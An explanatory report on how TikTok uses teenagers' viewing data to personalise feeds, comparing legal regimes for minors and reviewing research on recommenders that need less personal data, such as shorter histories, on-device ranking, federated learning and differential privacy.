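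Any test of these controls will soon be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their results were valid only for a short time. Separately, New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a refresh button that didn't work.

Teenagers can download their data to see some of what TikTok holds about them, but this takes effort. Kondo and colleagues set aside up to an hour to guide each participant through requesting and downloading their records, and gave each family a £10 gift card for this part of the study. TikTok's files list only times and links, so the researchers also had to look up each video. A list of videos also doesn't show what TikTok inferred from them, such as an estimated age group.

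Deleting an account limits profiling the most, but it may not remove all the data. If TikTok bans an account as underage and the user doesn't prove their age, it generally deletes the account and the associated data after 120 days. It told the Canadian regulators that it keeps some information, such as customer service records, purchases, and an email address or phone number. The rules may differ for a teenager who closes her own account, and she would also lose the service. One participant in the study by Kondo and colleagues wanted to keep the service but be able to erase their history at any time and have the algorithm discard everything it had inferred. Others worried that they would lose some features if they deleted their history.

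### Can a teenager refuse?

Even a teenager who understood all this would have to accept the profiling or go without a TikTok account. Amnesty International argues that companies undermine people's right to decide how their data is used when they make access conditional on consent. The Canadian regulators found that TikTok hadn't explained its practices properly. TikTok could correct that by explaining them better, but Amnesty's objection would still apply even if every user understood the explanation.

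One could argue that teenagers who dislike TikTok's terms don't have to use it, and that many free services depend on advertising. The strength of this argument depends on what a teenager would lose by giving up the app.

Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) reports on an autumn 2025 survey that asked American users aged 13 to 17 why they used each app.

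| Reason | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's entertaining | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| To connect with others who share their interests | 75% | 78% | 73% |
| To know what's going on with friends and family | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| To get news | 45% | 39% | 26% |

Teenagers can find entertainment elsewhere, but they can't easily move their friends to another app. Giving up TikTok would probably disrupt most users' social lives less than giving up Snapchat or Instagram, though two-thirds use it partly to keep up with people they know. That figure includes those for whom this is only a minor reason, so it doesn't show how many would feel cut off. Switching to Reels or Shorts wouldn't avoid profiling, since those feeds choose videos in a similar way.

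The youngest users may not see that they have a choice about sharing their data. Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, the third round of the ICO's research, followed 30 British children aged 8 to 17 between October 2025 and January 2026. They rarely saw giving up data as a decision, and treated it as a normal part of using technology. Older teenagers can see the choice and still find it hard. A 16-year-old in the study by Kondo and colleagues knew it was possible to give companies less data from then on, but wanted to keep watching YouTube and Netflix.

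Age is only part of the problem. The Canadian regulators found that TikTok hadn't obtained valid consent from adults either, and 16-year-olds reason about as well as adults on average. A good explanation could therefore help many older teenagers understand the profiling, but it wouldn't let them refuse the profiling and keep the app.

Consent would mean more if users could agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. A girl might let TikTok use her age to filter out mature videos and her recent views to choose the next one, but refuse to let it keep a year of viewing history or collect her purchases from other websites. Users who tapped "Agree and Continue" accepted all of this at once. Separate choices would help only if TikTok still worked reasonably well for people who refused, which depends on how good a feed it can offer with less profiling.

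## What does the law require when the user is a minor?

Lawmakers have five main ways to protect minors who can't easily refuse profiling. They can require a parent's consent, limit the purposes for which a company uses data, set protective defaults, restrict the feed, or bar children below a certain age from having an account. Many of these rules leave out 13- to 17-year-olds or do little about data collected as users watch videos.

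| Type of rule | Main examples | Ages covered | Effect on data from watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | COPPA in the United States | Under 13 | Covers it, with an exception that allows some personalisation |
| Limits on purpose | Privacy law in Canada and Europe | All ages, with more protection for children | Covers it, but regulators have rarely applied the limits to teenagers' feeds |
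| Protective defaults | British Children's Code, EU guidelines | Under 18 | Mostly concerns what other users can see |
| Limits on the feed | Laws in New York and California, EU proposal | Under 18 or under 16 | Restricts its use for recommendations |
| Minimum ages | Australia, EU proposal | Under 16 or under 15 | Ends collection through the child's own account |

### Consent by a parent

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It covers services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know that a particular user is under 13. A 2024 press release from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reposted by Westwood Minute, lists the main duties. Companies must tell parents what data they collect, get parents' consent, limit how they collect and use the data, and delete it when parents ask or when they no longer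 need it.

COPPA covers viewing records if the company links them to an identifier, such as a device number, that lets it recognise the same child over time. A service that collects such an identifier and no other personal data can use it to personalise content without asking a parent. It can't use the identifier for behavioural advertising or to "amass a profile" of a particular child. The line between personalising content and amassing a profile is unclear when a recommender draws on thousands of past views.

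The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent before they share a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service. They also need a written retention policy and can't keep the data indefinitely. The rule now lists biometric identifiers, such as face templates and voiceprints, as personal data. The FTC also proposed barring companies from using an exception to the parental consent requirement for techniques that encourage children to use a service, including machine learning, but it left this out of the final rule.

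TikTok's dispute with the US government over COPPA began with musical.ly, the app it absorbed. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5.7 million and accepted a court order to follow COPPA and take down videos made by children under 13.

The Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance in August 2024, alleging that they had broken both the law and the order. It said TikTok had knowingly let children open regular accounts and exchange videos and messages with adults, and had unlawfully kept the children's email addresses and other data, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department also alleged that in Kids Mode, the restricted version for under-13s, TikTok recorded children's activity, built profiles from it, and shared data with companies such as Facebook to win back children who had become less active.

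On 21 August 2026, the Justice Department and TikTok announced a $400 million settlement, in which TikTok admitted no wrongdoing. TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million once a court cancelled the 2019 order (Security Systems News, *DOJ announces $400M TikTok settlement over children's privacy allegations*). The deal needed court approval (Claims Journal, *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case*, 2026).

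The sum is about 70 times what the company paid in 2019, but the settlement seems to have changed little about the data. According to Sasipornkarn (2026), in *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*, the department didn't specify any action beyond the payment. The reported terms don't require TikTok to delete children's data or retrain the models trained on it. The department argued that TikTok had already changed its ownership, management and privacy practices, and said the negotiations had led to better age controls and more parental oversight.

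If the 2019 order were cancelled, the government could also no longer ask the court to punish TikTok for disobeying it. It would have to prove a new violation of COPPA instead.

COPPA no longer covers the 15-year-old in the viewing log, because its protection ended on her 13th birthday. TikTok doesn't have to ask her parents before recording that she watched the acne clip for 32 seconds. Members of Congress have proposed extending the law's protection to older teenagers. The House of Representatives has also passed a broader bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. At the end of September, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning' We Are Looking For?* (Mackiewicz, 2026) listed it as one of two bills still under consideration.

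The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, sets a higher age. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child is 16, although each country can lower the age to as little as 13. Germany has kept 16. According to legal scholar Stephan Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a 15-year-old there would still need her parents' agreement even if a new EU law let her open an account by herself.

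The European rule has a large gap, because consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. A company can also use data that it needs to fulfil a contract with the user, or that serves its own "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the user's. If it can justify a personalised feed on one of those grounds, it doesn't need a parent's consent for it.

### Limits on purpose

Parental consent doesn't help much if parents know as little about the profiling as their children do. Canadian privacy law therefore also requires that companies handle personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even with consent.

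The Canadian regulators applied this test to the underage children on TikTok. They found that the company had no legitimate need to collect these children's data for targeted adverts and recommendations, since it didn't want them as users. Better wording in the privacy policy couldn't have made this collection lawful.

The regulators found that TikTok lacked valid consent from teenagers aged 13 to 17, but they did not find that profiling them was always inappropriate. TikTok could continue profiling them if it explained the practice properly. It agreed to improve its privacy information, publish a plain-language summary for teenagers and introduce the three new age models. It also stopped letting advertisers target under-18s in Canada, except by generic categories such as language and approximate location. The regulators called the complaint "conditionally resolved" and said they would monitor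 TikTok's progress.

These commitments limit how advertisers can target teenagers, but TikTok can still use watch time to choose a teenager's next video. The federal commissioner can't fine companies under Canada's main privacy law for businesses, and going to court would have taken longer than accepting the commitments.

European regulators can impose fines, and they have used this power against TikTok.

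| Regulator and date | Fine | Main reason | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, April 2023 | £12.7 million | TikTok used children's data without parental consent and explained its practices poorly | Mainly children under 13, from 2018 to 2020 |
| Ireland, September 2023 | €345 million | TikTok made children's accounts public by default and nudged them towards less private choices | Users aged 13 to 17, and some under 13, in late 2020 |
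| Ireland, May 2025 | €530 million | TikTok sent data to China unlawfully and didn't tell users enough about it | European users of all ages |

The ICO, the British privacy regulator, estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 were using TikTok in 2020. The fine comes to about £9 per child. TikTok appealed, arguing among other things that it used the data for artistic purposes, for which the ICO has less power to impose fines. A tribunal rejected that argument in July 2025, more than two years after the fine, without yet deciding whether TikTok had broken the law. TikTok also challenged the €345 million fine in the Irish High Court and the EU's General Court.

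Of the two 2023 fines, the British one concerned children who should not have been on the platform, and the Irish one was largely about exposure to other users. Neither was about the recommender's use of watch time. As with private accounts, TikTok could correct the settings that led to the Irish fine and still keep the same viewing log.

In March 2025, the ICO opened an inquiry into how TikTok uses the personal data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos, and whether this exposes them to harmful content. The inquiry was still open at the end of 2025. Opening it was not an accusation that TikTok had broken the law, and a recommender that uses teenagers' data isn't automatically illegal in Britain. Britain's version of the GDPR, kept after it left the EU, requires companies to use personal data fairly and to collect no more than they need for their purpose. The ICO could ask, for instance,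 whether TikTok needs a year of viewing history when the most recent few hundred views would work nearly as well.

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, allows a company to process the data of a user aged 13 to 17 only if the teenager gives informed consent or the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing a service the user asked for. TikTok could argue that the girl asked for a personalised feed by opening the app, so the law's effect on watch time depends on how narrowly the courts read "strictly necessary".

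### Protective defaults

Most people leave settings alone, so a rule about defaults can protect a teenager who never opens the settings menu. Britain applied this idea to profiling early. The ICO's Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021, calls for profiling of under-18s to be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to have it on, taking account of the child's best interests. The code isn't a separate law, but the ICO considers it when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law.

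Under the code, a company also doesn't have to offer an off switch for profiling that is essential to the core service a child has requested. TikTok could say that a personalised feed is its core service. A regulator could reply that the core service is watching short videos, which doesn't require a personal history. If TikTok is right, the default has little effect on the apps that profile teenagers most.

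In the EU, Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Small companies are exempt. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 28 is vaguely worded, so in July 2025 the European Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to comply. The European Commission (2025) gives private accounts as an example of a suitable measure, because they reduce the risk of unwanted contact.

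By default, only accounts that a minor has accepted should be able to interact with her, and other people should not be able to download her videos, according to *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. 5Rights adds that location, camera and microphone access, autoplay and push notifications should be off by default, and that platforms should not encourage minors to change these settings.

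Most of these defaults don't stop the platform from recording what someone watches. Even with autoplay off, TikTok could record how long the girl stayed on each clip, and it would also learn which clips she chose to start. But she might watch less, which would generate fewer records.

The guidelines aren't binding, as Dreyer points out, although the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has complied with Article 28. On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would turn many of them into law, the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). According to Galissaire, it would ban platforms from designing their services in ways meant or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, and rewards that they lose if they don't return regularly.

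The Commission has since proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties.

### Limits on the feed itself

A default setting doesn't limit profiling much if the platform can still use a teenager's viewing history to choose every video. Newer rules therefore regulate the recommender directly, and several distinguish between explicit and implicit signals.

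The 2025 guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish between explicit and implicit signals, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. 5Rights says platforms should give priority to what minors deliberately tell them and use implicit signals only when this is in the child's best interests. *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, lists watch time among the implicit signals and says recommenders should not capture all or most of a minor's activity on the platform. A minor's feedback on recommendations should have a lasting effect on the feed.

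The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer users of any age at least one version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling. TikTok offers one in the EU, but users have to switch to it themselves.

The KIDS Act proposal would go further for minors. Its Article 10 sets out four duties, as summarised by Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*:

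1. give the most weight to preferences that minors state explicitly;
2. switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour;
3. use no personal data collected outside the service;
4. avoid recommending content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition.

The second duty would affect almost every entry in the girl's viewing log. TikTok could use her like for the algebra lesson to recommend videos, but by default it could not use her two viewings of the acne clip to recommend more skin-care videos. The third duty would stop TikTok from using her purchases on other websites to choose videos. It would make little difference to TikTok's existing promise not to use activity outside the app to personalise minors' adverts in the EU, because that promise covers adverts rather than video recommendations.

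Much would depend on the phrase "by default". If minors could turn behavioural recommendations back on with one tap, platforms would have a strong reason to encourage them to. Article 10 also addresses the use of signals rather than their collection, so it might not stop a platform from recording watch time for another purpose, such as measuring adverts. Data protection authorities would still decide whether the platform needed those records.

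Several US states have passed laws on minors' feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this broadly as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or their device. Exceptions include search results and posts from accounts the user has asked to follow. There is no exception for using past viewing, so the For You feed would need a parent's permission. State officials finalised the rules in July 2026, and platforms must comply by 25 January 2027, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026).

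California's law has a lower age limit but is stricter. In September 2026, the state banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s as part of a package of 13 bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Platforms face penalties of up to $50,000 per child, which only the state can enforce (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). At the maximum rate, violations involving 8,000 children would cost a platform as much as TikTok's federal settlement. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged the law in federal court.

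| Rule | Minors covered | Can watch time shape the feed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Under 18 | Only in the child's best interests | Published, not binding |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 10 | Under 18 | Not by default | Proposed |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Only if a parent consents | Platforms must comply by 25 January 2027 |
| California's AB 1709 | Under 16 | No | Passed, facing court challenges |

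At 15, the girl in the log could not get a personalised feed in California, but she could get one in New York if her parents agreed. The new California law would stop protecting her when she turned 16, while New York's would protect her until she turned 18.

### Minimum ages

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms, including TikTok, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty.

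In Britain, an Act of 29 April 2026 gave the government the power to restrict under-16s' access to online services, and ministers agreed to introduce either age limits or limits on features within 15 months, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The government has since announced a ban for under-16s, which LaCasse mentions alongside Australia's in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, lists France, Spain, China and Turkey among the countries that have introduced similar restrictions or say they will.

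The EU has not yet agreed on a minimum age for social media. In a November 2025 vote that created no legal duties, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 and a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to its press release *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that an expert panel recommended restrictions for under-13s and safer design in July 2026. The Commission chose 15 in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would replace differing national rules with one age.

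Under the proposal, parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with no more than one hour of use a day. These accounts would have to let parents approve contacts and limit their number. Children under 13 could not have accounts, but a parent could let them use a video service designed for their age through the parent's own account, with recommendations switched off. Platforms would have six months from the date the law applied to find existing accounts whose owners were under 15. They would have to disable these accounts and any whose owners' ages they could not establish.

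The proposed age limit would apply to any service with at least one of five risky features, one of which is a recommender based on profiling. The others include livestreaming to an open audience and contact with strangers. A service with none of the five could give a 13-year-old an ordinary account, so companies would have some reason to offer a simpler product. But Dreyer observes that every large platform now has at least one of these features.

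Age limits on accounts don't fully protect minors' privacy. Neither the proposal nor Australia's limit sets an age for watching without an account, which YouTube, for example, allows. A platform could still recognise a signed-out viewer by a cookie or device number and choose videos based on that browser's viewing history. Other rules, such as the KIDS Act's design duties, would have to prevent this.

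An age limit alone also does nothing for teenagers above it. Australia's law, for example, does not address a 16-year-old's watch time. The KIDS Act would combine an age limit with design duties that apply until users turn 18, which makes it more relevant to adolescent privacy than a ban alone. The Parliament and the member states must still approve it, and the Commission has been collecting feedback on it, according to *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

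### Does a limit on feeds restrict free speech?

American courts will probably decide how far the state laws can go. Minors have free-speech rights under the First Amendment, including a right to receive information. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises its own speech rights when it selects and arranges posts according to its content rules. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave.

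That exception is directly relevant to watch time. If TikTok's software shows a girl acne clips only because she watched others, it is hard to see what message TikTok is expressing. But TikTok also removes some videos, limits others to adults and breaks up runs of similar clips, which are editorial choices of the kind the court protected. The For You feed combines both methods, so each side can find support in the decision.

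In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of a 2024 California law take effect. The law requires parental consent before a platform gives a minor an addictive feed. The trade association NetChoice had asked the court to block it for all its members at once, but the judges reasoned that whether a feed is protected speech could depend on the platform's algorithm. Each company can still argue that its own feed is protected. The court did block a requirement to hide the number of likes by default.

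Calvert (2026) urges the courts to block California's newer law in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*. The best argument for his position is that some teenagers, such as those with a rare illness, may depend on recommendations to find speech they want. A law that removes personalised recommendations makes some videos much harder to find, even though it doesn't ban any.

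Supporters of feed limits can reply that the videos remain available and that the rule treats all subjects alike. A law against videos about dieting, for example, would be harder to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. Minimum ages are also harder to defend on free-speech grounds than feed limits, because they stop a 14-year-old from posting her own opinions as well as from seeing a personalised feed.

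A company can also agree to restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose. Meta did so in August 2026 when it settled a case over features that allegedly made its apps addictive for teenagers. *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (Stonelake, 2026), written by a former Meta employee who has sued the company, argues that the settlement proves such protections are feasible but that they might not survive constitutional review if Congress imposed them broadly.

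### Can platforms check ages without collecting more data?

Any rule that treats minors differently requires the platform to know which users are minors, so it has to check adults' ages too. Under the KIDS Act, the protective design rules would apply by default until a platform established that a user was over 18. An adult who wanted an ordinary feed might therefore have to prove their age. *EU faces revolt over social media ban for children* (The Daily Observer, 2026) reports that children's rights groups and privacy campaigners both criticised the EU's plans before the proposal appeared.

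The privacy objection to age checks is strongest when the platform or its contractor keeps a user's identity document, because a leak could then link the person's real name to an account. Facial age estimation needs no document, but it requires an image of the user's face and is least useful near the age limit, where a small error changes the result.

Other methods need less data. The Commission has developed an age-verification app that is meant to show a website only that the user is above a certain age, not their name or birthdate. Australia requires companies to destroy age-check data once they no longer need it for that purpose, and bars them from making a government document the only option. The KIDS Act would also let a platform skip the check for an existing account if it already had strong evidence of the owner's age. According to Dreyer, the Commission's examples of such evidence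 are the account's opening date and stored credit-card details.

These measures reduce the data a check needs, but users must still trust companies and app developers to follow the rules. Teenagers without a phone or identity document could also have trouble getting a digital proof.

Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by giving everyone the same privacy protection. A platform that used no one's watch time by default would not need to know whether a user was 17 or 18. *The Kids Aren't Alright Online* (2025), from the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls for child-safety laws that put young people's privacy first and respect free expression, which fits this approach better than a ban that depends on age checks. But the approach has a political disadvantage. In a July 2026 Pew survey cited by Mackiewicz, nearly six in ten American adults supported a ban for under-16s and 78%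 supported age checks. Limiting everyone's feed would cost platforms much more, and many adults who like their recommendations might object.

### Can regulators enforce the rules?

Teenagers will get around some of the limits. The ICO's 2026 survey found that over half of children would bypass age checks. They can use an older sibling's account or a false location. But the limits can still be useful if they don't stop everyone. If most 13-year-olds left an app, those not on it would have less reason to join because fewer of their friends would be there.

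Rules on the feed depend less on teenagers' cooperation, but outsiders can't see directly which signals a recommender uses. A regulator could partly test this with a sock-puppet audit, repeating the cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues with accounts registered to 15-year-olds. If watching cooking videos still brought more of them, the platform would probably be using watch time. The comparison would need many pairs of accounts, because feeds also vary by chance. The KIDS Act would require large platforms to file audited compliance plans, which could show officials more of the system than test accounts do.

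Slow enforcement may be a greater weakness than evasion. A child who was 12 in 2020, when many of the practices in the European cases took place, was about 18 when TikTok settled with the Justice Department in 2026. New laws don't by themselves speed up cases. Ministers from 13 EU countries have called the existing legal framework insufficient, but the think tank interface points out that at least four EU laws already contain provisions on children's vulnerabilities. The GDPR's limits on unnecessary data, for example, have applied since 2018, so a regulator could use them against excessive viewing histories without waiting for the KIDS Act.

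## Could a short-video feed work with less personal data?

To challenge long viewing histories under the GDPR, a regulator would need to know how much worse the feed would be without them. Engineers have studied parts of this question experimentally, usually because long histories are slow and expensive to process, not out of concern for privacy. A platform could also use different data, keep the history on the user's phone, or stop profiling altogether.

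### How many past views are enough?

*ChronicleRec* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long histories using a month of records from Kuaishou. One model could read a user's latest 100 actions and another up to 2,048. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a video the user clicked above one she didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. The model with 100 actions was right 53.1% of the time, and the one with up to 2,048 was right 56.0%.

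The short history therefore gave about half as much improvement over guessing as the long one. The short-history model also had only about half as many adjustable numbers, which may explain part of the gap. On a second dataset, of adverts for live streams, the latest 100 actions gave 96% of the improvement that a history of up to 4,000 actions gave.

The average Kuaishou user in this dataset had about 11,800 actions in the month, so 2,048 actions cover five or six days and 100 cover about six hours. On Douyin, Guan and colleagues found that using 10,000 past interactions instead of 2,000 improved the prediction of finished videos by at most 0.3%. For someone who sees 332 videos a day, 10,000 interactions cover about a month and 2,000 cover six days. The two companies used different measures, but for a heavy user, about a week of records seems to provide most of the benefit.

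A platform could therefore delete records after a week. The heavy user would still have about 2,300 records, but someone who watches 20 videos a day would have only 140. A limit on the number of records would treat these users more equally, although the platform would keep the light user's data longer.

Some commercial systems have worked with very little personal data. *Sliding Window Training* (2024) describes a recommender that used only the latest 100 items in each person's history so that it could respond quickly. But the company still held longer histories, which the paper proposes using for training. Limiting a model's input doesn't reduce data collection unless the company also deletes the rest.

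The newest records may not always be the ones to keep. *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* (2022) found that recent interactions help most and that a long history can even reduce accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues hid the latest 1,000 actions from their own model, it was still right 55.0% of the time, better than the model that saw only the latest 100. Old records are evidently a fair guide to taste when there are enough of them.

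A platform could also drop whole categories of data. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, one search and 25 videos were enough to fill roughly 40% of the feed with a chosen topic, without any contacts, likes or follows. At 30 to 50 seconds each, 25 videos take 12 to 21 minutes to watch. Data on contacts or purchases may help TikTok improve a feed slightly, but TikTok doesn't need it to find a strong interest.

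### Deleting the records that matter least

A fixed limit ignores differences between people. Someone who watches only football may need fewer records than someone with ten hobbies. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, therefore looked for the smallest set of records for each user that satisfies

quality with the reduced history ÷ quality with the full history ≥ target.

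With a target of 0.98, the recommendations can be at most 2% worse. One method starts with the full history and tries leaving out each record in turn. It deletes the record whose removal worsens the recommendations least, then repeats this until any further deletion would push them below the target.

They tested EASE and ItemKNN, two models that recommend items similar to those in a person's history. EASE is more accurate, and ItemKNN is simpler. The table shows the smallest share of records that any of their three search methods kept.

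| Dataset | EASE, 98% target | ItemKNN, 98% target | EASE, 100% target | ItemKNN, 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (films) | 49.3% | 27.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens (films) | 60.8% | 15.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Million Song Dataset | 67.3% | 49.1% | 97.8% | 88.2% |

With EASE, a platform like Netflix could do without half of its users' records if it accepted a 2% loss in recommendation quality, but it would need nearly all of them to avoid any loss. ItemKNN needs less data but recommends less well. On Netflix data, it scored 0.324 with full histories, while EASE scored 0.375 with half of the records removed. A company that wants to use less data would do better to give a good model fewer records than to switch to a simple one.

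People with long histories needed a smaller share of their data. With EASE and a 99% target, Netflix users with fewer than 88 films needed 78% of their records, while those with 352 to 440 needed 46%. The heavier users still needed more films in total, roughly 160 to 200 each. Users with similar amounts of data also differed a lot in how much they needed, perhaps because some have more varied tastes.

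The choice of records matters a great deal. When the researchers picked records at random, they had to keep about 95% of them to reach the same 99% target. The platform must therefore hold the full history before it can work out which records it doesn't need. The search also takes a lot of computation, with more than 6,000 trial recommendations for the average Netflix user at the 98% target.

These reductions apply only to the data used to choose items for a person, not to the data used to train the model. The same is true of an earlier experiment, *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), which withheld between 6% and 99% of a person's records. The average loss in accuracy was small compared with the differences in accuracy between users, but the system had trained on the complete records of 70% of users. A person can share less and still get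 recommendations that are nearly as accurate because the model has learned from other people's complete records. If a law limited only minors' data, a platform could still train on adults' data, though adults' viewing may be a poor guide to what 14-year-olds like.

None of these films and songs started playing automatically. Leysen and colleagues didn't test short-video histories, but more of that data may be unnecessary for recommendations because it includes many quick swipes that reveal little.

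### Asking people what they want

A platform could rely on what users tell it instead of how long they watch, as the EU's KIDS Act proposal would require by default for minors. At VK's rate of one like per 35 views, someone who watches 134 to 224 videos a day would like four to six of them, or more than 100 a month. That is probably enough to identify a person's main interests. But that average doesn't describe someone who never likes anything, and negative feedback is much rarer. In the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed, about 71% of users didn't flag any videos in a month.

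The platform could ask such people to choose topics, as the newsletter service Substack does when someone opens an account. Hales and Hawkins object that few people update their choices, and that teenagers may find managing them tiring. A girl who chose "dance" at 13 may not care about it at 15. A short question every month or two would help, but the feed would still miss interests she couldn't name.

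Surveys can also help correct a feed that counts all viewing as enjoyment. Chang and colleagues used them this way on YouTube Shorts, with a model that predicts three numbers for each view: how much of the video the person will watch, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether their response will be positive or negative. The model learns the third number from likes, dislikes and survey-style feedback, among other signals. The score used to rank videos combines the first and third numbers but omits the second, because someone who comments may have liked or disliked the video.

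This improved YouTube's measure of enjoyment, but it didn't reduce the data YouTube collects. The model still learns to predict watch time, among other things, and the system still uses all the usual information about the user, plus the survey answers. Chang and colleagues didn't test a version without watch data. Their result shows that a company can stop counting all watch time as a success while still recording all of it.

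De Toni and colleagues try to get more out of the few negative taps that people make. Their method raises the minimum score a video needs until few enough of the recommended videos in a set of past examples had been flagged. For *n* examples and a limit of α, the rule is

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average share flagged + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the flagged share can be at most about 0.9%. The rule guarantees the limit only on average, so a particular girl could still see more unwanted videos than the limit allows. The rule also leaves gaps in her feed, which the method fills with videos she has already watched and not flagged, so even a system built around explicit feedback can depend on a viewing record.

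Analysing the videos themselves can replace some viewing data. Zalando's first personalised feed, trained on what people had watched, brought only modest gains. Dzhoha and colleagues report much larger gains from a version that used software to interpret the pictures in a video and match them to products the customer had looked at. Zalando had few viewing records at that stage, so the difference would probably be smaller on TikTok. The shopping history Zalando used instead may be just as private.

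### Keeping the history on the phone

With on-device processing, the app keeps the viewing history on the phone and ranks the videos there. The server might send embeddings for 10,000 candidate videos, which would take about 2.6 megabytes if each embedding has 64 numbers, as in VK's dataset, and each number takes four bytes. The phone compares the embeddings with the girl's history and requests only the videos it selects.

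Kuaishou's engineers reported in 2022 that they had put a small ranking model on users' phones. It reordered videos the server had already selected, based on reactions too recent for the server to have used, and likes rose by about 8%. The purpose was speed, and Kuaishou's servers still did most of the work. The test shows that phones can handle part of the ranking, but it doesn't show that the company could do without the data.

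A full-sized model is harder to fit on a phone. The long-history models that Huang and colleagues tested have about 1.23 billion adjustable numbers, which would take up nearly five gigabytes at four bytes each. Shorter histories would reduce the computation, since Douyin's model needs about 20 times as much to process 10,000 past interactions as to process 500.

The server would still know which videos the phone had downloaded. It wouldn't have to learn that the girl watched the acne clip twice and skipped the football, but a list of clips chosen to suit her is already revealing. Advertising could also require some viewing data to leave the phone, because an advertiser who pays only for views of at least six seconds needs some proof that they took place.

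Keeping data on the phone protects a teenager against leaks from the company and misuse by its staff, but the feed could still detect that she lingers on diet videos and show her more.

### Learning from everyone without collecting everything

A phone has only its owner's history, so it can't discover by itself that people who like acne clips often watch videos about exam stress. Federated learning is a way to find such patterns without gathering the raw records:

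1. The server sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone adjusts the model using its own viewing history.
3. The phones send back the adjustments but not the histories.
4. The server averages the adjustments and updates the model.

In 2019, researchers at Huawei found that a standard recommendation method trained this way was about as accurate as the ordinary version. Their data included film ratings, and their model was far simpler than those that run short-video feeds.

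The adjustments can reveal what the histories contain. In a simple version, a phone changes only the embeddings of videos its owner has watched, so the list of changes is a viewing history. To prevent this, phones can add random numbers to their adjustments. These numbers cancel out when the server adds all the adjustments together, so the server can recover only the total.

Even a total can reveal something about a person with unusual tastes. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

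Suppose a platform wants to know how many people finished a clip. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" at random. Someone who finished the clip will report "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who didn't will do so 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves anything, but if 40% of all answers are "yes", the platform can calculate that about 30% of viewers finished:

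(0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.30.

This estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point with 10,000 viewers and about ten points with 100. The noise has little effect on the platform's estimates for popular clips, but it can hide the patterns that help someone with a rare illness find others who have it.

The protection also weakens with every answer. If a girl's phone reports on 200 clips a day in this way, the ratio for the whole day can reach 3 to the power of 200, which would leave her viewing history unprotected. To protect the whole history, the platform has to add much more noise or ask much less often.

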